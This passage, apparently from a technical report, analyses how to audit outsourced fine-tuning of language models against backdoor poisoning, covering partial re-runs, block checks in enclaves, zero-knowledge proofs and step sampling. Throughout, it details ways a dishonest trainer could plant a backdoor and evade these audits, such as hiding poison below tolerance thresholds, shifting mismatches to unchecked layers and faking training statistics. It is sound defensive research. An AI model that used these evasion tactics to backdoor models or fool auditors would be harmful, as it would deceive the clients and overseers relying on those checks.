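The trainer could run the backward pass through the early layers with faster, nondeterministic kernels, and the head would still match. Small differences in the early layers wouldn't build up, because the auditor reloads the trainer's early weights before the next check. But the auditor could no longer check those layers exactly. With gradient clipping, the auditor would also have to use the exact gradient norm the trainer reports. If the head shares its table with the input embedding, the whole backward error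 signal has to match as well. Nobody has measured how much time this would save the trainer.

The trainer does most of the extra work. An honest trainer has to use deterministic kernels for every step, because the auditor chooses which steps to check only afterwards. The 13.4% overhead is equivalent to 168 extra steps over the insurer's 1,250. Checking the head in 50 of those steps, at 46% of a deterministic step each, takes the auditor about as much work as 26 ordinary steps. The insurer would probably pay for both, and would spend more on the deterministic training than on the checks. Hawkeye would move the extra work to the auditor, who would do it only for the steps they check.

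It is also unclear whether a re-run with frozen layers uses the same kernels as full training. The matrices in the forward pass have the same sizes, which suggests it does. But when a layer doesn't need gradients, the framework can skip saving its intermediate values, and a compiler may then combine operations differently. Arun and colleagues note that even arranging the same numbers differently in memory can change the order of addition on a single chip. An auditor who uses the freed memory to process more examples at once could also change that order.

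This remains untested, because Seddik and colleagues allowed a tolerance and Xia and colleagues froze none of the trained layers. Operations with a fixed order, like those in RepOps, should avoid most of the problem because their order doesn't depend on which layers need gradients.

With ordinary deterministic kernels, the auditor could run the forward pass exactly as in training, with no layers frozen, and stop the backward pass below the head. This loses the memory saving but keeps most of the compute saving. Before relying on either version, the trainer and auditor can run one harmless step twice on the same machine, once in full and once in part, and compare the hashes of the head.

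## Checking other layers without re-running the whole model

If the auditor checks only the final layers, as in PoTS, the trainer can change the early ones undetected. In the model with two weights, suppose the trainer computes w₂ from the declared example but w₁ from the secret target t = 3. It reports the correct w₂ = 1.9, but w₁ = 1.2 instead of 0.8. The auditor recomputes only w₂ and accepts. At the next step, the auditor starts from the same false w₁ as the trainer, so both get w₂ = 1.7464 and the auditor still doesn't detect the fraud.

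If the client needs only the final layers trained, the auditor can easily close this gap by comparing the early layers with the base model and rejecting any change. But full fine-tuning and LoRA both normally change layers throughout the network.

Research on backdoors doesn't identify one part of the network that an auditor could check alone. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which planting a backdoor typically took coordinated changes in several layers or large changes to particular parts of the weights. The poisoned Llama 3.2 3B model had changed most near the input. Jin and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B by editing layers 7 to 10 of its 32 layers with each of two published methods, BadEdit and Concept-ROT. A final-layer check would not re-run any of those layers. Attackers who edit weights choose which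 layers to change, so these tests show only that a backdoor can sit in those layers.

### Cutting the run into blocks

AFTUNE, Jin and colleagues' system, lets an auditor re-run any group of layers without running the ones above or below. The trainer divides the run into blocks of, for example, four neighbouring layers over eight consecutive steps.

The computation inside a block depends only on the layers' weights and optimizer memory at the start of the block, and on what arrives from neighboring layers at each step. The layer below supplies activations (internal values) in the forward pass, and the layer above supplies gradients in the backward pass. For the top block, the declared replies replace the gradients from above and are used to compute the loss.

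At every step, the trainer saves the activations and gradients at the edges of each group of layers. It also saves the weights and optimizer state at the start and end of each group of steps. It keeps these records and sends their hashes to the client as a commitment. Neighbouring groups of layers share an edge, so the trainer saves and hashes each edge only once. For 32 layers in groups of four, that makes 9 edges instead of 16.

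To check a block, the auditor:

1. loads the weights and optimizer memory from the start of the block and compares their hashes with the commitment;
2. loads the activations that enter from below and the gradients that enter from above, and checks their hashes too;
3. runs the forward pass through the block and compares the result with the recorded activations at the upper edge;
4. runs the backward pass and compares the result with the recorded gradients at the lower edge;
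5. updates the weights, repeats this for the remaining steps, and compares the final weights and optimizer memory with the trainer's.

The hashes have to match exactly, but the re-run results only have to agree within a tolerance for rounding.

Gradient clipping complicates this because the clipping factor depends on the whole model's gradient. Jin and colleagues' update rule uses only each layer's own gradient and leaves out clipping. To include it, a trainer could commit to the squared length of each block's gradient. These squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole gradient (4 + 1 = 5 in the two-weight model). An auditor who checks one block can confirm that block's squared length and use the sum to compute the clipping factor.

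### How local checks add up to a check of the whole

In the two-weight model, w₁ can serve as the lower block and w₂ as the upper one. In an honest step, the activation at the edge between them is w₁x = 1, and the gradient at that edge is the error times w₂, which is 2. A trainer who wants the poisoned value w₁ = 1.2 needs a gradient of −2 there, but can commit to only one gradient for that edge.

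If the trainer records an edge gradient of 2, an auditor who repeats the lower block gets w₁ = 0.8 instead of the reported 1.2, so the lower block fails. If the trainer records −2, the lower block passes, but an auditor who repeats the upper block with the declared target gets an edge gradient of 2, so the upper block fails. The trainer can choose which block fails but can't make both pass.

The same reasoning works for any number of blocks. The client knows the hashes of the base model and of its own letters and replies. If the lowest block passes, the activations at its upper edge are right, so the next block's input is right, and so on up to the loss. In the same way, the gradients are right from the top block down, and so are the new weights, which are the starting point for the next step. If every block passes, the final weights are the ones the recipe produces, apart from any deviations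 the tolerance allows.

Jin and colleagues require the service to publish the base model's hash before it signs any fine-tuning contract, so that it can't prepare a poisoned base model for a particular client. This doesn't protect against a backdoor already in the base model that every client receives.

A passing block shows only that its results follow from its recorded inputs, which may be false. In the example with −2 on record, the lower block passes even though w₁ is poisoned. Every false update makes at least one block fail, but a trainer can often confine the mismatch to a single block, which an auditor who checks only some blocks may miss. The trainer must therefore commit to all the blocks before the auditor chooses which to check.

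### Checking weights that the client may not see

A client that receives the weights can run these checks on its own hardware. If the service keeps the weights secret, the client can't load a block, and it has no reason to trust a check that the service runs alone.

AFTUNE solves this by running the checking program on the service's machine inside a protected enclave, a part of the processor that shields code and data even from the machine's owner. The processor signs a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, so the client can confirm remotely that the service hasn't swapped in another one. The enclave then loads the secret weights, re-runs the block and returns only the verdict.

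Enclaves are slow and have limited memory. Jin and colleagues' enclave had 16 GB, the most their platform supports, and the weights of Llama-3.1-8B alone fill that at 2 bytes each. Of their four models, they could train only ViT-Large, a small image model, entirely inside the enclave, and this took 211 seconds instead of 6.8. In AFTUNE, the service therefore trains on ordinary graphics processors, and the enclave later repeats selected blocks on a CPU. Several enclaves can check different blocks at the same time.

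This arrangement requires the client to trust the maker of the processor. Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on the enclave itself, and their guarantees fail if one succeeds. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang consider this dependence a liability for agreements between states, because only a handful of companies make such hardware. It probably matters less to an insurer that hires a cloud service.

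### What recording and checking cost

Jin and colleagues measured resource use over 2,048 training examples, or 128 steps with batches of 16. They used full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent in bfloat16.

| Model | Block size | Added training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 layers × 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers × 8 steps | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
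| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers × 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 layers × 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers × 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers × 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |

Using larger blocks means fewer edges in total, so the trainer saves and hashes less data. Hashing usually accounts for most of the added time, because training stops until it finishes. But each check of a larger block takes longer, and rounding errors build up over more layers and steps.

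AdamW adds more overhead than plain gradient descent because the trainer also has to save and hash the optimizer's running averages. For Llama-3.1-8B with blocks of 4 layers and 8 steps, it raises the added training time to 33%, the storage to 207 GB and the time per check to 83 seconds. LoRA lowers the added training time to about 16% and the time per check to 34 seconds, but it still needs about 115 GB of storage because the activations and gradients at the block edges are as large as before.

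To save storage, the trainer keeps the weights for only every eighth group of steps and recomputes the others when the auditor asks for them. In the AdamW example, recomputing them takes up to 22 seconds. The block check allows for rounding differences, but the recomputed weights have to match the committed hashes exactly, so the trainer needs deterministic kernels and the same hardware as before.

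Suppose the insurer has Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned with AdamW on its 20,000 letters, which are about as long as the texts in these tests. Training and recording together take about 19 minutes and produce about 2 terabytes of records. The 1,250 steps are divided into 157 groups of eight and the layers into eight or nine groups, which gives roughly 1,400 blocks. Checking every block in one enclave would take about 32 hours, a hundred times as long as the training. The service can divide the work among many enclaves, but most clients will probably check only a sample of the blocks.

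### Rounding errors and harmful changes

The enclave repeats on a CPU what the trainer computed on a graphics processor, so the results differ slightly even when the trainer is honest. The check has to allow for these differences, and Jin and colleagues tested whether a trainer could hide a backdoor within that tolerance. They searched for the smallest change to the weights that would plant one, and favored the attacker by allowing changes to all the weights at once and requiring the backdoor to work on only one example. The changes still had to be orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors in bfloat16. The BadEdit and Concept-ROT backdoors also produced large deviations when the team checked the two affected blocks.

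This is good evidence that the check catches a backdoor added in a single edit, but weaker evidence that it catches one added gradually. A trainer could make a small change within the tolerance at the end of every group of steps. Over 157 groups, changes in the same direction could add up to 157 times the tolerance, which might be enough to add a backdoor. Later training could undo some of this, but Jin and colleagues did not test it. Su and colleagues' attack on Proof-of-Learning succeeded even when the auditor repeated every step, which suggests that the risk is real.

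The honest errors may also have been unusually small. Going from 8-step to 16-step blocks means storing one fewer checkpoint of Llama-3.1-8B, and it cuts storage by 15 GB, or about 2 bytes per weight, which suggests that the trainer kept the weights only in bfloat16. If so, at the team's learning rate of 0.00001, plain gradient descent changes a weight of 0.02 only if its gradient exceeds about 6, because rounding cancels smaller updates. Many weights probably didn't change in either the original run or the re-run, so rounding could rarely make them differ. Errors could be larger in a run that keeps 32-bit weights.

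AFTUNE also lets the client check a model's answers after training by repeating part of the forward pass, but bfloat16 was too coarse for this. Jin and colleagues looked for the smallest changes to the activations at the block edges that would change the model's prediction. Many were about as small as bfloat16's rounding errors, so no tolerance could reject the attacks and still accept honest answers. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding errors fell by three to four orders of magnitude, well below even the smallest successful attack. Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32-bit precision for checking answers.

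They add that a provider has little time to compute such an attack while a customer waits for a reply. During training, however, the trainer can take as long as necessary. Checks of a training run also compare activations and gradients at block edges, but the team's attacks on training altered only the weights. An auditor who checks a bfloat16 run therefore can't assume that every harmful change at an edge would exceed the tolerance, a problem that exact matching would remove.

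### Checking the input end or the output end

Jin and colleagues recommend looking for poisoned data by checking only the input blocks, which contain the lowest layers. The auditor feeds the client's declared letters into each block and compares the resulting activations with the recorded ones. Checking the insurer's 157 input blocks this way would take about 3.6 hours in one enclave instead of 32.

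A swapped letter is much easier to detect in these activations than in the weights, because each letter has its own activations, while the gradient averages over the whole batch. If the trainer replaces one of 16 equally long letters, and the new letter's activations are unrelated to the old one's, the relative error is √(2/16), or about 35%. In practice the error will be somewhat lower, because the activations of different texts are partly similar. Changing a single word among 2,048 tokens gives a relative error of at most about √(2/2,048), or 3%, before the change spreads to later positions. The auditor can still find it by comparing each position separately.

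A passing check on an input block confirms that the declared text entered the network and that the update to the lowest layers follows from the recorded gradients, but not that those gradients came from the declared replies. A trainer who expects the auditor to check only input blocks can process the declared letters honestly there and switch to activations from poisoned letters in the next block up, where the auditor won't catch the switch. Checking only input blocks therefore works only against a trainer who doesn't expect it, and an auditor should also check some higher blocks.

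PoTS, a protocol by Seddik and colleagues, checks the final layers. Its auditor repeats the whole forward pass, so a match ties those layers' update to both the declared letters and the declared replies, and the trainer can't substitute other activations partway through the pass. But the auditor needs access to all the weights, whereas checking an input block requires only a few layers.

Checking AFTUNE's top block is not a substitute for PoTS, because the check starts from activations that the trainer recorded at the block's lower edge, and those may come from poisoned layers.

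An auditor who checks only the lowest and highest layers can miss changes in between. The trainer can run the declared letters honestly, update those layers correctly, and then alter layers 7 to 10. The input-block and final-layer checks will both pass. The auditor has to re-run a block that contains the altered layers to catch the change.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can replace the enclave when the weights are secret. It lets the client verify that a statement about hidden data is true without learning anything else about the data. The trainer computes the proof, which is a file of a few megabytes in the systems below, and the client checks it in seconds or less. The client doesn't repeat any training or have to trust the trainer's hardware, but producing the proof takes a lot of computation.

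*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs for LoRA. The trainer first commits to the data, the starting model and the settings. For each step, the trainer proves that the batch came from the committed data and that the forward pass, the backward pass and the AdamW update followed the declared rules. The trainer then combines these proofs into one that covers every step and every trained layer, including those in the middle of the network. When the team secretly changed the learning rate or an AdamW setting, the proof failed.

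The check shows only that the data match the commitment. If the trainer alone makes that commitment, it can include poisoned letters from the start. The insurer should therefore hash its letters itself and insist that the trainer use that hash.

With LoRA matrices of width 8 and texts of 2,048 tokens, proving a step took 16.8 seconds on a server with several graphics processors. At width 16, it took 31.2 seconds. Checking the final 4.1 MB proof took less than 0.2 seconds. At 16.8 seconds per step, the insurer's 1,250 steps would take about 6 hours to prove. But Akgül and colleagues don't name the base model, and the time depends heavily on its size.

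In *VeriLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much longer proving times for named models. On one A100 graphics processor, proving a LoRA step on a single example took 122 seconds for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for an OPT model with 13 billion. The client could check each proof in less than 4 seconds. Liao and colleagues describe proving as about a thousand times slower than ordinary training, but an ordinary step on the 3-billion-parameter model took 0.89 seconds, which makes proving about 140 times slower for that model. If the time grows in proportion to the number of examples, proving one pass through the insurer's 20,000 letters with the same model would still take about four weeks.

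These proofs also don't cover the exact computation a graphics processor performs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues explain that the underlying mathematics needs exact arithmetic, so existing systems convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. Akgül and colleagues also replace functions such as softmax with approximations. Their models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2% to 3%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proofs for the processor's actual arithmetic and estimate that a working prototype for pretraining is about three years away.

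Shang and Chen's Fine-Tuning Integrity system takes less work because it proves much less. It compares only the starting and final weights, not the steps in between. The trainer proves that the difference Δ between them stays within agreed limits for each part of the model. A limit can apply to the size of Δ, the number of weights that changed, or the rank of Δ. For example, a LoRA update P · Q of width 8 has a rank of at most 8.

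For example, the trainer can prove how many weights changed without revealing them. Suppose three weights go from (5, 7, 2) to (5, 8, 2), and the trainer secretly commits to the change (0, 1, 0). The client picks random multipliers, say (3, 4, 6). The weighted sum is 55 for the old weights and 59 for the new ones. The difference of 4 equals the weighted sum of the declared change, so the proof passes. If the trainer had also raised the last weight from 2 to 3 without declaring it, the new sum would be 65 and the difference would be 10 instead of 4, so the proof would fail. The trainer proves that the sums agree without revealing the weights or the position of the change. The real system uses numbers from a very large range, so it almost always detects an undeclared change.

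For a model with 7 billion parameters, the proof took 8.2 minutes to produce on one A100 and 0.3 seconds to check. These times cover the whole fine-tuning run, however many steps it had.

The limit on size seems to be looser than Shang and Chen report. They say the test almost always rejects a change 10% above the limit ε. The test gives each weight's change a random sign, adds up the results, and repeats this m times. A change passes if no sum exceeds ε√(2 ln(2m/δ)), where δ is the permitted chance of error. With their δ of 2⁻³⁰ and 10,000 sums, this threshold is about 7.8ε. A change of length 1.1ε typically produces sums of around 1.1ε, which would almost never reach the threshold. By this formula, the test would reject changes reliably only at more than twice the limit.

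Such a proof can rule out large or unexpected edits. If the insurer and the trainer agree that certain layers stay frozen, the trainer can prove that those layers did not change. If the agreement allows only LoRA updates of width 8, a trainer who rewrites a whole layer will fail the check. But the proof does not show which data the trainer used. If an employee slips poisoned letters into a LoRA run of width 8, the update still has a rank of at most 8, so the rank proof passes. Shang and Chen acknowledge that harmful behaviour can fit within the permitted limits and recommend testing the model's behaviour as well.

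## Choosing which training steps to re-run

An auditor who re-runs only part of a training run must choose which steps to check and keep the trainer from learning the choice in time to act on it. The chance of catching a dishonest trainer then depends on how many steps the auditor re-runs and the method for choosing them.

### Why the trainer must commit before the auditor draws

If the insurer announces before training that it will check steps 100, 400 and 900, the service can run those three honestly and poison any of the others. Announcing the choice after training is no better if the service can still edit its record. If the service poisoned step 400, it can go back to the weights from step 399, run the declared batch and record the honest result. The weights recorded for step 401 will no longer follow from those for step 400, but the insurer won't check step 401.

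The trainer must therefore commit to the whole record before the auditor draws the sample. In Xia and colleagues' protocol, each step's record contains a hash of the previous one, so a single hash at the end fixes all the records and their order. The trainer publishes this hash together with a hash of the final weights, which ties the record to the delivered model. The auditor confirms receipt and only then draws the steps to re-run.

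The trainer must also be unable to predict or influence the draw. If the sample depended only on the record's hash, the trainer could keep changing a harmless detail of the record and rehashing it until the sample missed every poisoned step. Against an audit that catches 99% of cheats, this would take about 100 tries. Xia and colleagues therefore mix in a number from a public randomness beacon, which publishes a new random number at regular intervals. They use the first number published after the trainer has committed to the record. Su and colleagues suggest using the hash of a later blockchain block for the same purpose. An auditor that doesn't need to convince anyone else that the draw was fair can generate the random numbers itself.

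### Drawing steps while the run continues

If the auditor waits until training ends, the trainer has to store everything the auditor might ask for, and a poisoned run continues to the last step. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to one epoch at a time. The auditor draws a few stretches of that epoch to re-run, and the trainer deletes the other checkpoints. On small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, this reduced checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

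But early checks can give away information. Jin and colleagues warn that a trainer who observes them may learn how often the auditor checks and which positions it prefers, and then cheat elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues add that the check is weaker if the auditor fixes the total number of draws and reveals them one epoch at a time. If the auditor spreads 10 draws at random over five epochs, all 10 fall in the first four epochs in about 11% of runs (0.8¹⁰), and a trainer who has counted them can then cheat in the fifth without risk.

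The auditor can avoid this by deciding whether to re-run each step separately, with the same probability every time, after the trainer has committed to that step. The trainer then can't use earlier choices to predict later ones. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that chooses steps this way. It saves the training state before each update, replays the update with a fixed probability, and then discards the saved state. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and needed at most 11% more memory. But the replay runs on the trainer's own machine, and the practical version assumes the trainer cannot tamper with the obfuscated program that signs the records.

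### The chance of drawing a bad step

Suppose a run has N steps, k of them are bad, and the auditor draws s different steps at random. The first draw misses the bad steps with probability (N − k)/N. If it does, N − 1 steps remain, of which N − k − 1 are good, so the second draw misses with probability (N − k − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying the probabilities for all s draws and subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance of hitting at least one bad step:

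P = 1 − (N − k)/N · (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) · … · (N − k − s + 1)/(N − s + 1)

For N = 200 and s = 10, Xia and colleagues get 5.00% with one bad step, 22.83% with five and 40.85% with ten. When s and k are small compared with N, the chance is close to

1 − (1 − s/N)ᵏ

which gives 22.6% for five bad steps.

Only the steps that the trainer falsified count towards k. Poison in step 50 changes all the later weights, but steps 51 onwards can still follow correctly from the poisoned weights, in which case re-running them does not reveal the poisoning.

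This gives the trainer a reason to concentrate the fraud in a few steps. An employee who wants to train the insurer's model on 400 poisoned letters can put one into each of 400 batches or fill 25 batches of 16. If the insurer fully checks 50 of the 1,250 steps, it is almost certain to include at least one of the 400 poisoned steps, but has only a 64% chance of including one of the 25. If the employee instead edits the weights once by hand, only one step is bad, and the insurer has a 4% chance of checking it.

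An auditor who starts from a saved checkpoint also re-runs the steps between the checkpoint and the drawn step. With 200 steps and a checkpoint after every fifth, drawing 10 steps at random means re-running about 28. In an example with five bad steps, Xia and colleagues calculate that the extra steps raise the chance of covering at least one bad step from 22.83% to 55%. Drawing 28 separate steps and re-running only those would give about the same chance, 53%. Saving fewer checkpoints therefore reduces storage without making each re-run step much less useful.

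### When a small chance of detection is enough

A low detection probability can still deter a trainer if the penalty is high. Xia and colleagues consider a trainer who gains G if the fraud succeeds and loses Λ if the auditor catches it. On average, cheating loses money when

Λ / G > (1 − P) / P

For detection probabilities of 5.00%, 22.83% and 40.85%, the penalty has to exceed 19, 3.38 and 1.45 times the gain.

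Su and colleagues' formula for the deposit also accounts for the fee and false alarms. Suppose the insurer pays 1,000 dollars for the fine-tuning, a backdoor is worth 10,000 dollars to the service, and the audit wrongly rejects 0.5% of honest runs. The service must then deposit about 13,700 dollars if the audit has a 40.85% chance of catching a backdoor, and about 210,000 dollars if the chance is 5%.

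Both calculations assume that the trainer weighs expected profit and would pay the penalty. A rogue employee doesn't lose money when the employer forfeits its deposit, so penalties work better against a company that skips work to save money than against an insider who plants a backdoor.

### Aiming at the input blocks

Jin and colleagues apply the same formula to AFTUNE's blocks, groups of neighbouring layers over several steps. Their figures for Llama-3.1-8B, with 2,048 training examples and blocks of 4 layers by 8 steps, include these:

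| Fraud | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping 25% of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Poisoning 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Poisoning 10% of the examples | 10%, input blocks only | 97.8% |
| Changing 10% of the weights in one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

Skipping steps is easy to detect because it affects the blocks of every layer. Poisoning is harder to detect because an attacker can pack the 205 poisoned examples into consecutive steps, which affects only two input blocks, since each block covers 8 batches of 16 examples. Checking a fifth of all blocks at random finds at least one of the two with probability 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Using blocks of four steps instead of eight would double the number of affected blocks and raise the probability to 59%.

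The 97.8% figure equals 1 − 0.15², so it fits an auditor who checks about 85% of the input blocks. The 10% therefore seems to mean a tenth of all blocks, all taken from the lowest layers. In a separate case, an attack with 1,401 poisoned examples affects at least 22 input blocks of four steps each, so an auditor who checks only a tenth of the input blocks catches it with probability 90%.

If the trainer moves the mismatch to a higher block, the 97.8% detection rate of targeted checks drops to zero, but random checks of 20% of all blocks can still find it. Jin and colleagues advise clients to keep their strategy secret and to wait until training has finished before running targeted checks.

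### Using the trainer's reports to choose steps

Training produces numbers that might point to unusual steps. Xia and colleagues have the trainer include the loss and the size of the weight update in each committed record. For every step, the auditor takes the change in loss since the previous step, measures how far it lies from the run's median, and divides by the typical spread. The auditor does the same for the update size and adds the two results:

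score = |loss change − median| / spread + |update size − median| / spread

The 15% of steps with the highest scores form a suspicious group. The auditor makes about 80% of the draws from this group and the rest from all the steps not yet drawn. The auditor uses the scores only to choose which steps to check. For each drawn step, the auditor restores the last checkpoint before it, re-runs the training up to that step, and rejects the run if the weights or the reported numbers differ from the recomputed ones.

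Suspicion scores can guide which steps to re-run. For example, 8 of 10 draws from a 200-step run could come from the 30 most suspicious steps, with the other 2 drawn at random from the 192 steps not yet chosen. If five steps are bad and three of them are among those 30, the chance of drawing at least one bad step is 64.02%. If none of the five are among the 30, the chance falls to 5.15%. Drawing all 10 at random gives 22.83% in both cases. Splitting the draws evenly between the two groups would give about 50% and 12%, which reduces both the gain and the loss relative to random draws.

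The type of fraud determines which case applies. On a model with 7 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues secretly quadrupled the learning rate in five of 200 steps. In each of three runs, the suspicious group contained three of the five altered steps. When they skipped five updates instead, the group contained none of them in two runs and one in the third. A skipped update has a size of zero, which may not stand out because the learning-rate schedule shrinks honest updates towards zero near the end of training.

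They also tested a complete audit on a 100-step run of the 7B model. They planted a false loss report at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The random draw selected ten steps, including 35 and 51. The first seven passed, and the auditor rejected the run at step 35, where the trainer had reported an update size of 0 and the re-run gave 0.085. The audit took 145 seconds, and the training took 363. This shows that the whole procedure works, but a single draw is not enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

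### How much time guided draws save

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues calculated how many draws each method needs to have at least a 90% chance of selecting a bad step in a 100-step run. They then timed audits with that many draws on an honest run, so that no audit ended early with a rejection.

| Fraud | Random draws | Guided draws | Median audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
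| Learning rate × 4 in 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 265 s → 135 s (−49%) |
| Learning rate × 4 in 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 189 s → 62 s (−67%) |
| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | 265 s → 365 s (+38%) |

Time falls less than the number of draws because each draw can require re-running several earlier steps.

The team chose these budgets using labels that an auditor wouldn't have, which showed how many steps were bad and how many of those were in the suspicious group. An auditor who chose 12 guided draws because that number works against altered learning rates would have only about an 11% chance of selecting one of the five skipped updates.

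The comparison also omits the simple alternative of re-running all 100 steps once, in order. Checking each step as a separate target took 766 seconds because the prototype re-ran many steps repeatedly, computing 395 in total. At that speed, a single pass would take about 194 seconds, less than the 265 seconds for 37 random draws, and would check every step. Sampling should be more useful on longer runs, where the draws overlap less, and Xia and colleagues suggest sharing the overlapping work.

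A more basic weakness is that the trainer writes the reports. When Xia and colleagues replaced the reported numbers for the bad steps with smooth ones, none of those steps remained in the suspicious group. For the 200-step runs, the auditor then needed 92 guided draws, compared with 74 random ones. Re-running a bad step would expose the false report, but nothing would lead the auditor to that step. Similarly, none of the statistical detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested could distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that copied genuine statistics. Only re-running part of the training caught the fabricated runs.

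The evidence on backdoors has a further gap. Xia and colleagues measured real losses and update sizes for altered learning rates and skipped updates, but simulated them for poisoned batches. A poisoned batch need not produce an unusual loss or a large update. Until someone measures real poisoned batches, an auditor looking mainly for backdoors has little reason to stop choosing steps at random.

### Many trainers who take turns

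In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik and colleagues combine random checks with spreading the training over many trainers. The model's owner picks one trainer for each step. Honest steps gradually wear away a backdoor that malicious steps have planted, an effect the paper calls absorption. The owner checks 10% of the steps, rejects any poisoned updates found, and afterwards picks the trainers responsible less often.

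One test of this method used ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Half of the 100 trainers were malicious and added a 3 × 3 pixel patch to 30% of the images in their batches. After 10,000 steps without checks, the attack success rate was 99.52%. With checks and penalties, it was 7.20%, and the classifier's ordinary accuracy stayed at about 80%. The checks added 2.76% to the training time.

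A simple model of the process helps explain why absorption needs the other two measures. In one set of runs, the team estimated that two malicious steps are enough to plant the backdoor and that it survives 27 honest steps in a row. Let p be the share of steps that go to malicious trainers and q = 1 − p the honest share. If an honest step erases a half-planted backdoor and a malicious step restores a fading one, the average waiting times are

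steps to plant = (1 − p²) / (q · p²)

steps to remove = (1 − q²⁸) / (p · q²⁸)

| Malicious share of steps | Steps to plant | Steps to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | about 540 million |
| 20% | 30 | about 2,600 |
| 10% | 110 | about 180 |
| 1% | 10,100 | about 33 |

When half the steps are malicious, the backdoor returns almost immediately and almost never disappears. Absorption helps only when the malicious share is small, and the penalties are meant to reduce that share.

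The checks may work more slowly than the reported result suggests. Each time a check catches a trainer, the owner lowers that trainer's weight in the draw by 20%. Since a check catches only 9% of malicious steps, by a rough calculation each malicious trainer would be caught about six times over the 10,000 steps. Together, the malicious trainers would still get about a fifth of the steps at the end, and at that share the formulas predict a lasting backdoor. Either the simulation applied a stronger penalty than the paper describes, or real backdoors fade faster than the formulas imply. The second explanation has some support, because the attack success rate dropped from time to time even without checks, which should almost never happen when half the trainers are malicious.

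The defence also assumes that attackers don't know when training will end. Seddik and colleagues acknowledge that otherwise a malicious trainer could wait and poison only the last steps, leaving no time for the damage to be absorbed. The insurer would struggle to meet this assumption, because the recipe states the number of steps, and a learning rate that falls towards zero would reveal the end anyway. The insurer also hires a single service, so there are no independent honest trainers to undo the damage. In the experiment, a single malicious trainer reached an attack success rate of 99.80%.

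The result may not carry over to language models either, because backdoors in them have survived extensive further training. The experiment also simulated the checker, using the 30% cost and 0.9 detection rate that the team attributes to PoTS.

### Many cheap checks or a few full ones

Those two figures make it possible to compare final-layer checks with full re-runs at the same cost. Suppose the insurer will spend 3% of the cost of training on the audit, and 25 of the 1,250 steps are bad. With full checks it can re-run 3% of the steps, or about 38. If a full check catches every bad step it covers, the chance of catching the trainer is

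1 − 0.97²⁵ ≈ 53%

Final-layer checks at 30% of a step's cost cover 10% of the steps, or 125. With a detection rate of 0.9, each bad step has a 9% chance of being both drawn and recognised, so the chance of catching the trainer is

1 − 0.91²⁵ ≈ 90%

More generally, if the misses are independent, the final-layer check is the better choice whenever its detection rate is higher than the fraction of a full check's compute that it uses. If it uses 30%, a detection rate just over 0.3 is enough. The advantage shrinks as that fraction rises. With the same compute budget, the chance of detection is about 78% at the 46% estimated earlier for Falcon3 1B, and about 60% at the 74% for Llama 3.2 1B, which has a shared table.

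The calculation assumes that misses are independent, so a poisoned step that passes one check still has a 90% chance of failing the next. That is reasonable if random noise causes the misses. But a trainer who knows the threshold can poison each batch so lightly that the distance always stays below it. All 25 steps then pass, and checking more of them doesn't help. The final-layer checks produce only false alarms, while full checks that require an exact match still achieve 53% detection.

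An average detection rate can hide this problem. Suppose nine attacks out of ten always exceed the threshold and one never does. The average rate is 0.9, as before, but even an auditor who checks every step catches only 90% of the attackers. If attackers know which kind of poisoning stays under the threshold, they will all use it. Su and colleagues likewise say that their method aims to catch only deviations that exceed its calibrated limit.

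The auditor therefore has to judge how likely the poison is to show in the final layer. If it always shows, 125 final-layer checks catch the trainer with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. They beat the 38 full checks only if the chance that it shows is greater than 0.53 / 0.93, or about 57%. Seddik and colleagues tested no poisoned share below 10% in PoTS, so their results don't establish how likely this is for one letter in a batch of 16.

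Spreading 400 poisoned letters thinly, however, means the trainer must falsify 400 steps instead of 25, which makes full checks much more likely to hit one. The insurer can exploit this by dividing its compute between final-layer checks and full checks. For example, final-layer checks using 2% of the training compute cover about 6.7% of the steps, and full checks using another 1% cover a further 1% of the steps.

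| Use of the 3% budget | 25 heavily poisoned steps | 25 lightly poisoned steps | 400 lightly poisoned steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer checks only | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Full checks only | 53% | 53% | over 99.9% |
| 2% final-layer, 1% full | 84% | 22% | 98% |

The split is only slightly worse against heavy poisoning, and it closes most of the gap against a trainer who spreads 400 letters thinly. It does poorly only if the trainer can plant the backdoor with 25 lightly poisoned steps, meaning steps where the poison always stays below the final-layer threshold. In that case, the insurer should use its whole budget for full checks.

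The full checks in this comparison require deterministic training, which slowed the trainer by at least 9% in Xia and colleagues' tests on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. That is far more than the 3% audit budget. Without exact matching, full checks also need a threshold, and a trainer may be able to stay below that threshold too. If the run is deterministic anyway, the insurer could also require an exact match in the final-layer checks. Light poisoning would then fail, but a trainer who falsified only the early layers would still pass all 125 checks.

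## Poisoned data that the trainer declares

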